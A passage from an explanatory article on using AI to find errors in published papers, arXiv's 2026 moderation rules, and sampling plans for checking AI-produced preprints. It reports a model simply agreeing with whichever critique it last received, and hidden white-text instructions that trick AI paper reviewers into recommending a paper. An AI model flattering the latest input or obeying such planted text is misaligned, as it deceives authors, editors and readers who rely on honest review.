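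Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia and a colleague of Durrett's, looked at a few entries about papers he knew. The first entry on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the mass-metallicity relation. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal. Stars produce most of these elements, so galaxies with more stars tend to have a larger share of metals. In the distant past, galaxies of the same mass had a smaller share. Ma and colleagues simulated this history and compared the results with observations.

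Claude objected that the agreement "relies on mixing calibrations across redshift". Redshift indicates how far back in time astronomers are looking. They estimate the amount of oxygen in a distant galaxy from the brightness of particular colours of light from its gas. The formula that converts brightness into an amount of oxygen is called a calibration, and different calibrations can give quite different answers for the same galaxy.

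In this made-up example of the danger, the numbers are on the logarithmic scale astronomers use for oxygen abundance, where a difference of 0.3 means a factor of two.

| Calibration | Nearby galaxy | Distant galaxy | Apparent change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| B for both | 8.8 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| A for the nearby one, B for the distant one | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.6 |

Mixing the two calibrations makes the change look 50% larger than it is. The objection therefore describes a real risk, but whether it undermines the 2015 paper depends on how large the effect is there and how much agreement the paper claimed.

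Torrey thought it was perhaps generous to say that the simulations matched the observations, but he thought the evidence supported the claim, so he did not consider it an error. He was also unimpressed by the audit's "correct" version, which was not a complete sentence and relied too heavily on one calibration, PP04. The field generally avoids depending on any single calibration because each has known uncertainties. Durrett mentions that Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the audit cites as critical of the claim. This makes his defence of the 2015 paper more persuasive.

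A referee might well have asked Ma and colleagues to word the sentence more cautiously, but listing it among 872 major errors treats a disagreement about emphasis as a mistake.

### Momentum after a supernova

The fourth entry, which Torrey also examined, is about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on how to include exploding stars in galaxy simulations. Claude objected that a "per-neighbour sub-grid boost breaks the claimed exact momentum conservation". This objection is more technical, and a calculation can settle most of it.

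When a star explodes in a simulation, the program pushes each neighbouring parcel of gas away from the star. If the star was at rest, the pushes must add up to zero, because an explosion cannot set its own centre of mass moving. The blast then sweeps up more gas. While its energy E stays constant, its momentum is √(2mE), where m is the moving mass, so when its mass has grown to 100 times the original, its momentum has grown to 10 times. Simulations are often too coarse to follow this stage, so the program multiplies the pushes by a boost factor. Physicists call this factor sub-grid because it represents events too small for the simulation to resolve.

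Two neighbours might, for example, have pushes of −1 to the left and +1 to the right. If a boost multiplies both by 10, the pushes become −10 and +10 and still cancel. But if the program calculates a separate boost for each neighbour, and the moving mass grows 100-fold on the left and only 64-fold on the right, the boosts are 10 and 8. The pushes then add up to −2, and the whole gas would drift to the left for no physical reason.

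Claude's reasoning is sound if the boosts differ and nothing later in the program restores the balance. Its objection would be a false alarm if the program corrects the total afterwards, or if the claim of exact conservation covers only the pushes before the boost. A physicist could check by simulating one explosion in uneven gas and adding up the momentum. If some were left over, the physicist would then need to test whether it was enough to change the simulated galaxies. A discrepancy of one part in a million would make the word "exact" wrong without affecting any of the paper's conclusions about galaxies.

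### How many of the 872 are real

Torrey's review isn't enough to estimate how many of the 872 reported errors are real, because he chose papers he knew, and the two discussed here share an author, Philip Hopkins. Durrett's statement that "a lot" of the errors are really the AI's is therefore also an extrapolation from a few cases. Those cases are still enough to show that 872 is not a count of confirmed errors.

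A random sample would give a much better answer. Suppose the project picked 40 of the 872 entries at random and sent each to a specialist who had no part in the audit or the paper. If the specialists confirmed 10 as major errors, the best estimate for the whole list would be about 220, with a plausible range of roughly 120 to 350. Forty entries chosen because they looked convincing, or because they looked weak, could not support such an estimate.

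The specialists would also have to separate serious errors from trivial ones, as a test in economics shows. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by *The Economist*, which worked with Refine, a company that checks research. Refine randomly picked 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several leading models reviewed them, and a person checked the results for serious errors. The exercise produced 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The other issues were matters such as interpretation or a table that disagreed with the text. Reporting only the total would have given a very misleading picture of the papers.

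Before Handmer's audit, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to count errors in published AI papers. In any field, checking a sample of the reported errors measures only false alarms. Estimating how many errors the LLM missed requires papers whose errors are already known.

### Why counterexamples are easier to confirm

Mathematicians have an advantage here, because a model can sometimes show that a theorem is false by producing a single case in which it fails. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero upwards holds for the first forty values, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm this in a few seconds without knowing how the model found it.

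Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, has used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interest him. He reports in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that the AI found a mistake in five papers, and that he confirmed all five. He estimates that he can verify a concrete counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

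Five correct reports out of five is encouraging but doesn't rule out a substantial rate of false alarms. If a quarter of the AI's reports were false, there would still be about a 24 per cent chance that all five were correct. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

One of the five was his own, from 2023. He had long doubted a calculation in the paper, so he asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check it. According to the model's output, the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain functions, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. If the theorem is true, as it seems to be, no counterexample could have revealed the mistake.

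### Fewer errors in the newest preprints

In a much larger search, Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv preprints and look only for explicit counterexamples. Gehrunger describes the search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team divided the results into four classes.

| Most serious problem found | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 preprints) | August and September 2026 (137 preprints) |
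|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intention is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

An edge case might be a theorem stated for all whole numbers when the author clearly meant all except zero. Among the older preprints, 64 per cent had a counterexample of some kind, but only about one in eleven of those had a major error. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was then verified, but he doesn't specify whether by people or programs. If a model verified them, some of the major errors could be false alarms, although a false counterexample is easier to expose than most mistaken criticism.

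The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of the older preprints and 2 of the 137 newer ones. At the old rate, about eight of the newer preprints would have major errors. Chance alone would produce two or fewer in only one or two of every hundred such samples, so the fall is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because with only two cases the new rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent. The fall in counterexamples of every kind, from 64 to 39 per cent, is based on far more cases.

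Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him in private that they do this. If so, newer preprints contain fewer errors, but the true error rate may have fallen proportionally less than the measured rate. Suppose 10 preprints in 100 have a major error and the model can find 6 of them. If every author used that model first and corrected what it found, the true rate would fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, while the rate measured with the same model would fall from 6 per cent to zero.

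He also suggests that part of the fall may have occurred because the model missed more errors in the newer preprints. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from August and September acknowledged the use of AI, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that AI wrote. If so, the newer preprints could be no better than the older ones.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by inserting false theorems of similar difficulty into both groups. If the model found fewer of the inserted errors in the newer preprints, that would support the second explanation. Researchers could also ask authors whether they had checked their drafts with AI, and see whether the fall occurred only among those who had. Finally, they could search with a different model, which might find errors that the authors' own checks had missed.

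Physicists can use counterexamples to check exact theorems, as Tooby-Smith did with one about the stability of Higgs potentials. Many claims in physics aren't exact theorems. For example, a single galaxy can't refute the claim that a simulation agrees reasonably well with observations, so a reviewer has to judge how much disagreement is acceptable.

### An author who rechecks his own papers

Andreas Karch, the physicist who wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's test, sends one of his old papers to GPT-6 Astra each day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. He did not say how many of the comments pointed to real errors, and a comment may concern anything from a misprint to a false conclusion. The 42 issues per paper in economics suggest that a model will nearly always find something to comment on.

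Karch's method avoids a difficulty of Handmer's audit, because the person who receives the criticism knows the calculation. He can often tell at once whether the model has found a wrong sign or misunderstood his notation, which might take an outsider days. But an author may dismiss a criticism too quickly, or may still believe the assumption that caused the mistake, so serious cases deserve a second opinion. OpenAI gives Karch a free high-tier subscription, which is a reason for some caution about his enthusiasm for the model but gives him no motive to find fault with his own work.

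### What models have missed

In late 2025, Jonathan Oppenheim tested AI models on a *Nature* paper in which Aziz and Howl claimed that classical gravity can produce entanglement. Physicists hope to learn whether gravity is quantum by testing whether two small masses become entangled through gravity alone. If classical gravity could also entangle them, a positive result would be much harder to interpret.

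Oppenheim and others had written a critique of the paper. He recounts in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that a model given only the paper was likely to call it impressive. When he told the model that the paper contained at least two significant mistakes, it did not find them. After he gave it the critique, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

As with Hsu's article, the model may simply have agreed with the latest document it received. This could have been tested by giving it a deliberately wrong critique of a sound paper and checking whether it agreed with that too.

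Other tests of the time gave similarly poor results. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and independent annotators confirmed the errors. No leading model scored much above 21 per cent.

Models have rapidly become better at finding errors, at least in economics papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured how often models detect known errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The first "reasoning" models, in early 2025, found about 30 per cent of the errors. The best models found about 83 per cent by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent in July.

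The 99 per cent figure comes from papers with one known error each. Models found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, and their stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which papers a person should check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an older model, Codex 5.5, to measure how many error reports were correct, so there is no false-alarm rate for Codex 5.6 Sol to set beside the 99 per cent. The test covers only the types of error on a list drawn up for policy research, which does not include wrong assumptions in quantum field theory calculations.

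The two economists then used an AI verifier on 1,000 AI-generated papers from their own project. It reported at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to the passage Cowen quotes. This rate isn't directly comparable to the one in ten for journal papers, because the methods differed.

An AI reviewer that performs well on accidental errors may still fail when an author tries to deceive it. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, Science News, July 2026) reports on this weakness. The crudest trick is to hide an instruction to recommend the paper, for instance in white text on a white page. An honest author can also mislead a model unintentionally, by making a statement vaguer until the model stops flagging it, even though the calculation behind it is still wrong.

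Theory papers seem to be harder for AI reviewers than the policy studies in the Zurich test. *The Economist* also describes an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, who found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace "the human judgment that locates the flaw in the first place". In physics, for example, the models that reviewed Hsu's article missed a flaw that Diósi could demonstrate with a short proof.

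## How arXiv and journals screen AI-assisted papers

Authors choose whether to run an AI check before posting a paper, but every paper submitted to arXiv must pass moderation before it appears. Moderation is much lighter than refereeing, but arXiv tightened it several times during 2026 in response to AI.

### What moderators look at

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the fields they cover. They check that a paper is in the right category, that it has the form of a scholarly article, and that it might interest researchers in the field. They can decline a paper that seems unoriginal or insignificant, that contains plagiarised or falsified material, or that still needs a lot of revision. They don't referee it, and they don't send the author comments on the science. Unless a preprint has also gone to a journal, no referee has read it.

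arXiv's moderators could hardly do more. According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, nearly 300 of them handle about 1,000 papers a day, or three or four each. If they had spent just one hour on every paper submitted in September 2026, the work would have taken each moderator about 135 hours, and redoing a long derivation can take days.

arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their results. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes a comment that the server is "in a tricky situation" because people now want it to judge papers' quality too. arXiv leaves that responsibility with the authors, each of whom is accountable for everything in the paper, however it was produced. They may use generative AI, but they have to report any significant use and cannot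 list a model as an author.

### A year's ban for unchecked output

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X what happens to authors who neglect this responsibility. According to his post, which 404 Media quoted, arXiv acts if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors never checked the model's output. His examples were references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the data in a table are illustrative and the author should fill in the real numbers.

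arXiv's penalty is a one-year ban, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept each of the author's papers before it can go on arXiv. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the second part more leniently to CERN Courier (2026), saying that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and that "in a number of cases" arXiv will require peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. The magazine describes the change as enforcement of existing policies, not a new rule.

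arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection program, and readers can file complaints about papers that got through. According to the news digest Particle.news, a moderator must document the problem and a section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal. All co-authors normally share the blame, provided they agreed to be on the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted without clearance, though it might suspend that person as well.

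Some reports made the rule sound much broader than it is. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) described it as a ban for submissions containing model-written errors, mistakes or misleading content. Dietterich listed those faults only to say that authors are responsible for them. A ban requires proof that nobody checked the model's output, so an error alone isn't enough.

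arXiv doesn't seem to have published a count of suspensions. 澎湃新闻 reports that it banned a group of authors over invented references in May, but gives no number, and this may be a garbled account of the announcement itself.

### Clean papers with wrong derivations

A wrong factor of two in the middle of a derivation isn't the kind of evidence Dietterich described, since a careful human could have made the same mistake. The December draft of Schwartz's C-parameter paper had a faked error band and a wrong central formula, but neither would have proved that he hadn't checked the model's work, and in fact he was checking it. However, a correct paper with one invented reference could get its authors barred from arXiv for a year.

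Dietterich thinks readers can't trust anything in a paper with such traces. That is reasonable, because someone who didn't check the reference list probably didn't recheck the algebra either. But a clean reference list is only weak evidence that someone rechecked the algebra.

It is becoming easier to produce a reference list with no invented sources. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining faults were subtler, such as citing real papers for claims they do not support. An AI agent can run the same kind of check on its own draft, so invented references may become rare even if the derivations get no better. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools change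 and users react to what arXiv does.

Many invented references still get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations made in 2025 were to works that do not exist. Preprint moderation and journals caught only a fraction of them. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, so the same screening is unlikely to catch errors that take days to find.

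### Twice as many papers in two years

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

arXiv has responded with a series of restrictions.

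| When | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Computer science review articles and position papers must pass peer review first |
| January 2026 | An academic email address is no longer enough for a new author |
| May 2026 | One-year ban for unchecked model output |
| October 2026 | Two new submissions a month per submitter, and no more than three active at once |

arXiv calls the October cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a small share of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up far too much of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope", of single studies cut into several articles, and of dense papers written by AI.

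The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. Large collaborations can get around it by taking turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, but someone who publishes alone can't. Schwartz released BootLoops on the day the cap took effect, and he is the sole author of at least eleven of the preprints. At two a month, those alone would take him about half a year to post on arXiv. Corrected versions of posted papers fall under a separate, looser limit, so the cap doesn't stop authors from fixing errors.

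Submissions rose again in the first month under the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4 per cent more than in September. They had risen much faster over the summer, from roughly 30,000 a month between March and July, but submissions also vary with the academic calendar. One month is not enough to tell whether the cap is working.

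### High-energy theory

arXiv's high-energy theory category, hep-th, covers string theory and the formal side of particle physics. Woit (2026), in *HEP-TH and AI*, compared three months of new hep-th papers in mid-2026 with the same months of earlier years and found about a third more. In August the number was 49 per cent higher than a year before. This is roughly in line with arXiv as a whole, where the number of new papers doubled in two years, an increase of about 40 per cent a year.

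The hep-th figures that Woit published in February were wrong because he had counted papers by the date of their latest modification instead of their first submission. Suppose physicists post 600 new papers every month and also revise 200 older ones. Counting by latest modification gives 800 papers for the most recent month and fewer for earlier months, because papers revised since then have moved to a later date. The chart shows a surge even though the number of new papers never changed. For the later figures, Woit used submission dates and asked ChatGPT to write the counting program. The dates are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

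The count doesn't show how many of the extra papers involved AI, or whether they are any good. Woit saw few that advertised their dependence on AI results. He looked quickly through the August papers and found no sign that they were better or more interesting, "rather the opposite". He has criticised string theory for decades, so he isn't a neutral judge of the field's output.

His post also illustrates how hard it is to recognise an AI-written paper by eye. He presented a preprint on testing string theory, later published in *Physical Review D*, as evidence of what AI agents can produce. One of its authors, David Marsh of King's College London, replied in the comments that no agent had written it. The "AI" in the university's press release was a machine-learning method that speeds up a statistical calculation.

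Physicists who commented on the post mostly found the models useful for numerical work and for learning unfamiliar subjects. Emil Martinec, a string theorist, joked that Claude "makes mistakes an order of magnitude faster than I can", which lets him explore more possibilities. He expects more derivative and wrong-headed papers in the field for the same reason.

### How polished writing lost its value as a signal

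Moderators and editors who have only minutes for a paper can no longer use good writing as a sign of quality. The best evidence for this is a study by Kusumegi and colleagues that includes 1.2 million arXiv preprints.

To detect the use of a model, the team measured how often each word occurred in abstracts written before 2023, when hardly anyone used ChatGPT. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and counted again. If, hypothetically, a word occurred in one human abstract in 1,000 but in one rewritten abstract in 50, its presence would multiply the odds that a model was involved by 20. A single word is weak evidence, but all the words in an abstract together can give a fairly clear signal. The team counted an author as an LLM user from the first paper whose score passed a threshold, and compared that author's output with that of similar authors who had not yet passed it.

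On arXiv, users posted about 36 per cent more papers. The team excluded core AI research so that the boom in that field wouldn't inflate the result. The increase was larger on bioRxiv, a biology server (52.9 per cent), and on SSRN, which mainly serves the social sciences (59.8 per cent). It was also larger for authors with Asian names, many of whom presumably write in a second language.

These figures may overstate the effect. An author can only be counted as a "user" after posting a paper, so the recorded start of LLM use is more likely to fall in a productive period. The team acknowledges that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity, and that people who choose to use LLMs may differ from those who don't.

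For the quality of the writing, the team used the Flesch reading ease score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text averaging 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34, while one averaging 30 words and 2 syllables scores about 7. Lower scores mean more complex writing. By this measure, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for ordinary preprints but a lower chance for LLM-assisted ones. The team found the same reversal when it measured promotional language.

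An editor who still trusts elaborate prose would therefore tend to favour the weaker LLM-assisted papers. But preprints from early 2024 had only a few months to get through review before the study's data ended in June. The comparison also can't show whether any papers contained errors.

The data end before models could do research calculations. The detector was trained to recognise the vocabulary of GPT-3.5, and there is no reason to think that today's models write the same way. It also checks only abstracts. Schwartz now uses LLMs in all his research but writes his papers himself, so such a detector would probably class him as a non-user. A physicist who did every calculation by hand but asked a model to correct the English might count as a user. The 36 per cent therefore can't be applied to 2026, and the study provides no information about papers in which a model did the physics.

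### What journals add

Journals send papers to referees, who are meant to judge the argument as well as its form. This is an advantage over moderation, but it didn't stop *Physics Letters B* from publishing Hsu's article.

The publishers' rules on AI deal mainly with honesty and confidentiality. The three main physics publishers are the American Physical Society (APS), which publishes the *Physical Review* journals; IOP Publishing; and Elsevier, which publishes *Physics Letters B*. By 2025, none of them accepted a model as an author, and all held the human authors responsible for the content and expected them to disclose substantial use of AI. Elsevier asked for a separate statement naming the tool and the reason for using it, except for basic spelling and grammar checks. Publishers often revise these policies, so the wording that applies to a new submission may differ.

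A referee can use a disclosure to decide where to look more closely, but only if it is specific. If an author reports using a model "to check results", the referee still can't tell which equations the model derived.

All three publishers also told referees not to upload manuscripts to outside AI tools, because the manuscripts are confidential. IOP and Elsevier did not want referees to use generative AI for the assessment itself. A referee who follows these rules may therefore be unable to run a check that the author could have run before submission. The confidentiality argument is weaker in physics than elsewhere, since the paper is often already public on arXiv. Better reasons for caution include the false alarms that AI reviewers raise and their tendency to miss flaws in theory papers.

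### Should the screening be stricter?

Supporters of stricter rules mostly argue that they are fairer to moderators and readers. The physicist who writes the blog 4gravitons (2026) said the ban for invented references was obviously "a good idea". Siddhesh Zādéy of Columbia University told *Nature*, according to 澎湃新闻, that the submission cap won't hold back research, because even two preprints a month take a lot of work. Victor Galitski, a physicist at the University of Maryland, thinks the cap isn't strict enough, since co-authors can take turns submitting. Philip Cohen, who runs SocArXiv, a social science server that allows one paper a week, accepts that people sometimes have good reason to post three at once, but says a rapid series of papers is usually a sign of AI slop.

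The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the number of hours its volunteers can spare. She argues that someone who works with agents can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. Rejected submissions also count towards the monthly cap, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's allowance. Avasthi discloses that Claude organised her complaints into a first draft, which she then argued with and revised.

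Sigurðsson conceded to *Nature* that the cap also delays good papers, and in October nearly 4,000 were waiting to appear. The cap saves moderators' time, but it doesn't separate correct papers from wrong ones, because it treats a careful author with three sound papers the same as a careless author with three bad ones.

Natalie Khalil, who founded the AI review company Reviewer3, argues that rejected papers will turn up on other servers. She would rather preprint servers did more checking, using tools that test whether a paper's code reproduces its results and whether its references are real. Her company would benefit from that, but the proposal has merit for papers whose results come from a program. It would do less for a long analytical derivation. Dietterich says that an author's ability to post bad work elsewhere is no reason for arXiv to accept it. arXiv is testing LLM-based moderation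 tools, but he says they are far from ready.

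## How to check 36 papers with limited expert time

Neither arXiv's moderators nor most referees have time to redo a derivation, so anyone who wants to use the BootLoops preprints has to decide which checks are worth their time. The mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts introduces its series on publishing with the same problem, that AI is making papers easy to produce but they "remain costly to referee". At 50 hours per paper, roughly what Schwartz spent supervising the C-parameter calculation, a group with 200 hours could check four of the 36.

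The error rates, detection rates and working hours in the examples below are illustrative assumptions, because nobody has measured them for this batch. A flawed paper here is one whose central claim is wrong.

### Checking a random sample

Acceptance sampling means testing a random sample from a lot, then accepting or rejecting the whole lot based on the results. The US military used it for bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship. Checking a paper doesn't destroy it, but NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, lists high cost and lack of time as other reasons to use the method.

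Suppose 4 of the 36 papers are flawed and specialists check 6 at random. They miss all the flawed papers only if all four are among the 30 they leave out. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to pick k things from n. The four flawed papers could be any of C(36,4) = 58,905 sets of four, and C(30,4) = 27,405 of those sets lie entirely among the 30. The chance of finding nothing wrong is therefore

C(30,4) / C(36,4) = 27,405 / 58,905 ≈ 47%

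If the specialists check 18 papers, it falls to C(18,4)/C(36,4) = 3,060/58,905, or about 5 per cent.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the number of flawed papers when all six turn out to be sound. With D flawed papers in the batch, the chance of six sound ones is C(30,D)/C(36,D), which is 5.2 per cent for D = 13 and 3.8 per cent for D = 14. By the usual convention, the 95 per cent upper limit is the largest D that gives this result at least a 5 per cent chance, which here is 13.

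| Papers checked | Chance of missing all 4 flawed papers | Most flawed papers still possible if all those checked are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 13 |
| 12 | 18% | 6 |
| 18 | 5% | 4 |
| 24 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 30 | 0.03% | 1 |

The figures in the table are for specialists who recognise every flawed paper they check. If they recognised only four in five, the chance of finding none would rise from 47 to 55 per cent if they checked six papers, and from 5 to 12 per cent if they checked eighteen.

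Specialists can save time by checking papers one after another and returning the batch to the author at the first serious flaw. If four of the 36 are flawed, they would find the first after checking seven or eight papers on average. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes plans like this, where early results determine whether to test more. It warns that they are hard to use when each test takes a long time, giving the example of a food-safety test that takes two or three days. Checking a physics paper can take weeks, so it may be better for several people to check papers at the same time.

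Checking a sample of the papers is more useful to someone who has to accept or reject the whole batch than to someone who needs one result from it. For example, a physicist who wants to use the W-boson integral learns little about whether it is correct from knowing that six papers on other subjects are sound.

The textbook also defines a "lot" as material accumulated under uniform conditions, which hardly describes a batch that ranges from Feynman integrals to the Voynich manuscript. Five of the companion papers are on subjects outside physics and have no specialist co-author. A random sample of six papers would miss all five of these 38 per cent of the time. It is safer to divide the batch into groups by type of claim and draw at least one paper from each.

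### When one program can spoil several papers

The formula for a random sample holds whatever caused the flaws, but the cause affects how likely the worst case is. If each of the 36 papers had an independent 5 per cent chance of being flawed, 13 or more would be flawed in only about one batch in 100 million. If 13 of the papers depended on one program that had a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious bug, the chance of 13 or more flawed papers would be at least 5 per cent. Checking a sample would then help only if the checkers avoided that program, because rerunning it would repeat the bug.

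Several BootLoops programs serve more than one field. Annihilator, for example, looks for an equation that a function or a sequence satisfies. Schwartz reports that Claude wrote it for Feynman integrals, then used it unchanged for evolutionary trees and again for the Watson integral. If only three papers used it, a random sample of six of the 36 would miss all three 57 per cent of the time. Testing Annihilator itself would cover all three.

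One kind of equation it finds is a recurrence, a rule that gives the next value from earlier ones. In the coin example from the work on evolutionary trees, a particular sequence with eight heads in ten tosses has probability 1/495 if every bias is equally likely. To add one more head, the recurrence multiplies this by (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), which gives 1/660. Direct integration for nine heads in eleven tosses gives 9! × 2!/12!, which is also 1/660. A wrong recurrence would probably fail a comparison like this.

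Annihilator also has to establish that no shorter equation exists, and a mistake there can leave every number correct. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each term is three times the previous one minus twice the one before that. Each term is also double the previous one. A program that found the longer rule and reported that no shorter one existed would be wrong, but it would still compute every term correctly.

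For this reason, the Watson proof, which depends on having the shortest equation, could be invalid even if the Feynman integrals agreed with independent values to a hundred digits. A tester should therefore check every program function that a paper relies on. To check the search for shorter equations, the tester could give Annihilator thirty series whose shortest equations are known and compare its answers with those of a second program that shares no code with it.

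Other shared programs need the same treatment. ERAS keeps error bounds narrow when many factors depend on the same quantity. It began in a calculation on linguistic data, and the papers on statistical mixtures and population genetics now use it too. It comes with test problems that every adapted version has to reproduce. Gatekeeper and Trust help check the other programs' output in every part of the project, so a bug in either could hide bugs elsewhere. A successful test applies only to the version tested, and Claude sometimes upgraded a program in the middle of a problem.

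If a shared program caused an error in a sampled paper, every paper that used the program needs checking, including those outside the sample. These extra checks aren't needed if the error came from somebody entering the wrong mass for one diagram.

### Letting a model choose what to check

A model can read all 36 papers and flag the ones that look wrong. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of flawed papers and 20 per cent of sound ones. If 4 papers are flawed and 32 are sound, it will flag on average 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 flawed papers and 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 sound ones. Experts would then have about 10 papers to examine, about 36 per cent of which would be flawed. Ten papers picked at random would include 1.1 flawed ones on average.

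The 26 unflagged papers contain 0.4 flawed ones on average, so each has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being flawed, compared with 11 per cent before screening. The model has a 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, chance of catching all four flawed papers, so there is still a 34 per cent chance that it misses at least one.

A false-alarm rate of 20 per cent may be optimistic, because models raise many minor issues in economics papers. Schwartz and colleagues' automated check flagged discrepancies in 78 per cent of the economics articles it covered. At that rate, 28 of the 36 preprints would go to the experts and the screening would save little time. The instructions should therefore limit the check to errors that change the central claim, and leave misprints for later.

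The 90 per cent figure is even less certain, because the screener may miss the same flaws as the model that did the work. Suppose the screener misses every flaw that comes from a misconception the two share, but still catches 90 per cent of the others.

| Flaws from a shared misconception | Flawed papers flagged | All flags | Flags that are right | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 3.6 | 10 | 36% | 0.4 |
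| 2 of 4 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 22% | 2.2 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 6.4 | 0% | 4 |

Getting 8 flags instead of 10 would not look odd, but more than five times as many flawed papers would be missed. If the screener shared all four misconceptions, an unflagged paper would be slightly more likely to be flawed than one picked at random.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed in their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong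 answers that it would also have given. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. The models in both studies are old, and choosing an answer from a list is very different from reviewing a derivation, so the 60 per cent figure can't be applied to physics papers. But the trend is a reason not to assume that better models will make more independent mistakes.

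Adding more models may help only a little, because their errors can be correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are uncorrelated and of the same typical size reduces the typical error by 42 per cent. With a correlation of 0.77, the reduction is only 8 per cent.

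A second model can still help find errors, though it may miss many of them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 test items. Two separate reviews by the model that produced the work found 43 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 57 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence.

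*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) concludes that current models are useful for generating comments under human supervision but unsuitable as screeners. It tested only two models, on manuscripts from a single venue. Still, the evidence on shared mistakes supports using flags only to decide which papers experts read first, not to declare a paper sound. Experts should also check some unflagged papers at random. If 2 of 28 unflagged papers were flawed, checking six at random would uncover at least one of the flawed papers 39 per cent of the time.

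### An order of work

The plan below takes 200 hours. It assumes that there are four important shared programs and that 16 papers get a closer look: the 10 that the model flagged and 6 others picked at random.

| Step | Who can do it | Record to publish | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | A programmer or numerical analyst | Versions, test cases and every failure | 40 |
| Central claim, all 36 papers | A specialist in the paper's field | The claim in one sentence, and a result that would refute it | 36 |
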